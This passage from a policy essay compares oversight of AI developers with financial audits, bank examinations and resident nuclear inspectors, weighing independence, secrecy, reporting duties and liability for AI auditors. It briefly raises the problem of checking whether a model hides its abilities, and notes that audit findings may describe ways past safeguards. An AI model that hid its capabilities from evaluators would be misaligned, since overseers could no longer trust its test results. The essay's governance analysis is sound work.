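| **Who appoints** | A committee of independent directors; the company pays | The bank regulator | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) |
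| **Independence** | No shares in the client; no consulting that conflicts with the audit; the lead partner changes after five years | Few loans from banks they examine; a one-year wait before some senior examiners can join those banks | No shares in companies that own plants; normally no more than seven years at one site |
| **Who receives the findings** | The directors, and investors through a published opinion | The bank and its regulators | The company, the NRC and usually the public |
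| **What stays secret** | The client's records and the auditor's working papers | Examination reports and ratings | Security details and trade secrets |
| **On breach** | Regulators can fine or ban the auditor; investors can sue | The regulator can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove managers | The NRC can fine the company or order a shutdown |

### Financial auditors

Financial auditors owe their clients confidentiality, but the law requires them to act if a client ignores a serious problem. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor that finds a likely illegal act must tell management and make sure the audit committee knows. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company won't deal with it properly, the auditor reports to the full board. The board then has one business day to tell the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). If the board doesn't,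 the auditor must send its report to the SEC within one more business day, even if the auditor resigns. Investors and the client can't sue the auditor over what that report contains.

AI auditors have no equivalent of section 10A. If an auditor found that a developer had skipped a test required by the developer's own framework, SB 315 would have the auditor include the finding in its report to the developer, which would then decide how much to redact from the state's copy. A clause modelled on section 10A would let the auditor send the finding to the attorney general without having to weigh its contract against its duty to warn.

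Listed companies that change auditors must also announce it within four business days, disclose recent disagreements, and ask the auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with their account. A similar rule would have prevented companies from leaving METR's four-company pilot without announcing it, but it might have kept some from joining.

After Enron collapsed, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. It banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to their audit clients, moved the choice of auditor from management to independent directors, and created a board to inspect audit firms. SEC rules also bar an auditor from having a direct business relationship with a client, except as an ordinary customer. An auditor that ran a joint business group with its client, as Accenture does with Anthropic, would almost certainly break that rule.

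Sarbanes-Oxley changed who could hire and fire a company's auditor, but companies still paid for their own audits. AI developers could make the same change without waiting for a law. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust or the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee could choose the auditors, set their fees and receive their full reports.

The comparison between financial and AI auditing is weakest for the published result. A financial auditor's opinion can be short because investors know which accounting rules it refers to. An AI auditor who published only "pass" would tell readers very little, because there is no agreed standard for what a safe model must do. AI auditors therefore need to publish more of their evidence, which gives them and the developer more to disagree about when the developer redacts the report.

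### Bank examiners

Bank examiners see nearly everything, including loan files, internal risk models and board papers. The law treats their reports as the regulator's property, and a bank normally can't publish the report about it, even a favorable one. The main justification is that a bad rating might frighten depositors into withdrawing their money, which could destroy a bank that still had time to recover.

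Silicon Valley Bank's failure in March 2023 showed the downside of this secrecy. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings about its safety and soundness, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had identified important weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them in time. Depositors and most investors knew nothing of the findings until the Federal Reserve published a review the following month. Earlier disclosure might have pressured the bank to fix the weaknesses sooner, but it might also have started the bank run sooner.

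The risk of a run helps justify confidentiality in bank supervision, but that justification is much weaker for AI. A developer's customers can't cause a run by switching to a competitor, and an unfavorable report doesn't make a model more dangerous unless it explains how to misuse the model. The EU's draft rules come closest to the bank model because they combine very deep access with no duty to publish, though there is less reason for that secrecy in AI.

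Bank supervision offers a good way to compare competitors. The Federal Reserve keeps its examination reports confidential but publishes each large bank's stress test results under the bank's name. These tests estimate how the bank would cope with a severe recession. A regulator could run the same safety tests on every AI developer's models and publish each score, while keeping the deeper examinations private.

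### Resident nuclear inspectors

A resident inspector at a nuclear plant is the closest match to an embedded AI evaluator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started stationing staff at plants in the late 1970s. The plant's owner must give them office space and access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to the usual security and safety checks. Workers may not tell each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

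METR's team has similar access at Anthropic, but only at the company's invitation. A nuclear company can't choose its inspectors or veto their reports. Most reactor safety reports are public, and the NRC can shut down a reactor based on them. An evaluator who thinks Anthropic should stop using a model can only try to persuade others.

Inspectors can miss a problem even when they work on site. Resident inspectors were at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's lid. Workers found the hole in March 2002, when only a thin steel lining was holding back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision to let the plant keep running past a deadline for inspections. A public agency can be too sympathetic to the industry even though its inspectors don't risk losing a client's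 fees.

Government inspectors can also keep secrets from the public. In 2004 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped publishing its findings on plant security because terrorists might use them, and it has since released only limited information about them. This exception is fairly narrow for a power station, where most safety problems have nothing to do with an attacker, but it could cover much of an AI inspector's report, because many of the important findings describe ways to get past a safeguard or obtain dangerous help. A law creating public AI inspectors would therefore need to require them to publish at least their conclusions and the number of serious problems they found.

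### Standards, liability and the supply of auditors

SB 315 requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a detailed body of rules. No comparable rules explain how to check whether a model is hiding its abilities, and voluntary standards such as AEF-1 mostly concern the conditions under which auditors work. AB 1405 is more realistic, since it requires recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". Until regulators choose standards, a developer and its auditor will have a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a proper audit.

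Liability for bad audits is just as unsettled. Investors who lose money can sue a financial auditor for negligence, which gives the auditor a reason to be thorough even when its client would prefer otherwise. None of the new American laws creates a similar claim against an AI auditor. Unlimited liability would probably drive small nonprofits out of the field, because a single catastrophe as these laws define it, with more than $1 billion in damage, would bankrupt any of them. A cap on liability is a possible compromise. After the Wirecard fraud, Germany raised its cap on what auditors of listed companies owe for ordinary negligence to €16 million, but left them fully liable for gross negligence. A much lower cap for AI auditors, backed by insurance, would still give them a financial reason to be careful.

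The shortage of auditors affects all of these rules. Uuk would let experts come straight from AI companies to work as EU evaluators, with no restrictions based on past ties until August 2028 and stricter limits afterward. This is a sensible compromise for two years if the experts declare their interests, because an evaluator who has never worked on a frontier model may not know where to look. He would also make them wait 12 months after their evaluation work before taking an industry job, which is the more important restriction while AI companies can pay so much more than a regulator.

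Demand for auditors may rise quickly. MLex (2026) describes California's laws as a first step towards further audit requirements. Large accounting firms could meet much of this demand, since they have the staff and already know how to test internal controls. Illinois requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, which a large firm can get by hiring a few. Such a firm could competently confirm that managers had signed every form before a release, but its ability to recognise when the tests behind those forms were too easy would depend on how much say it gave the experts.
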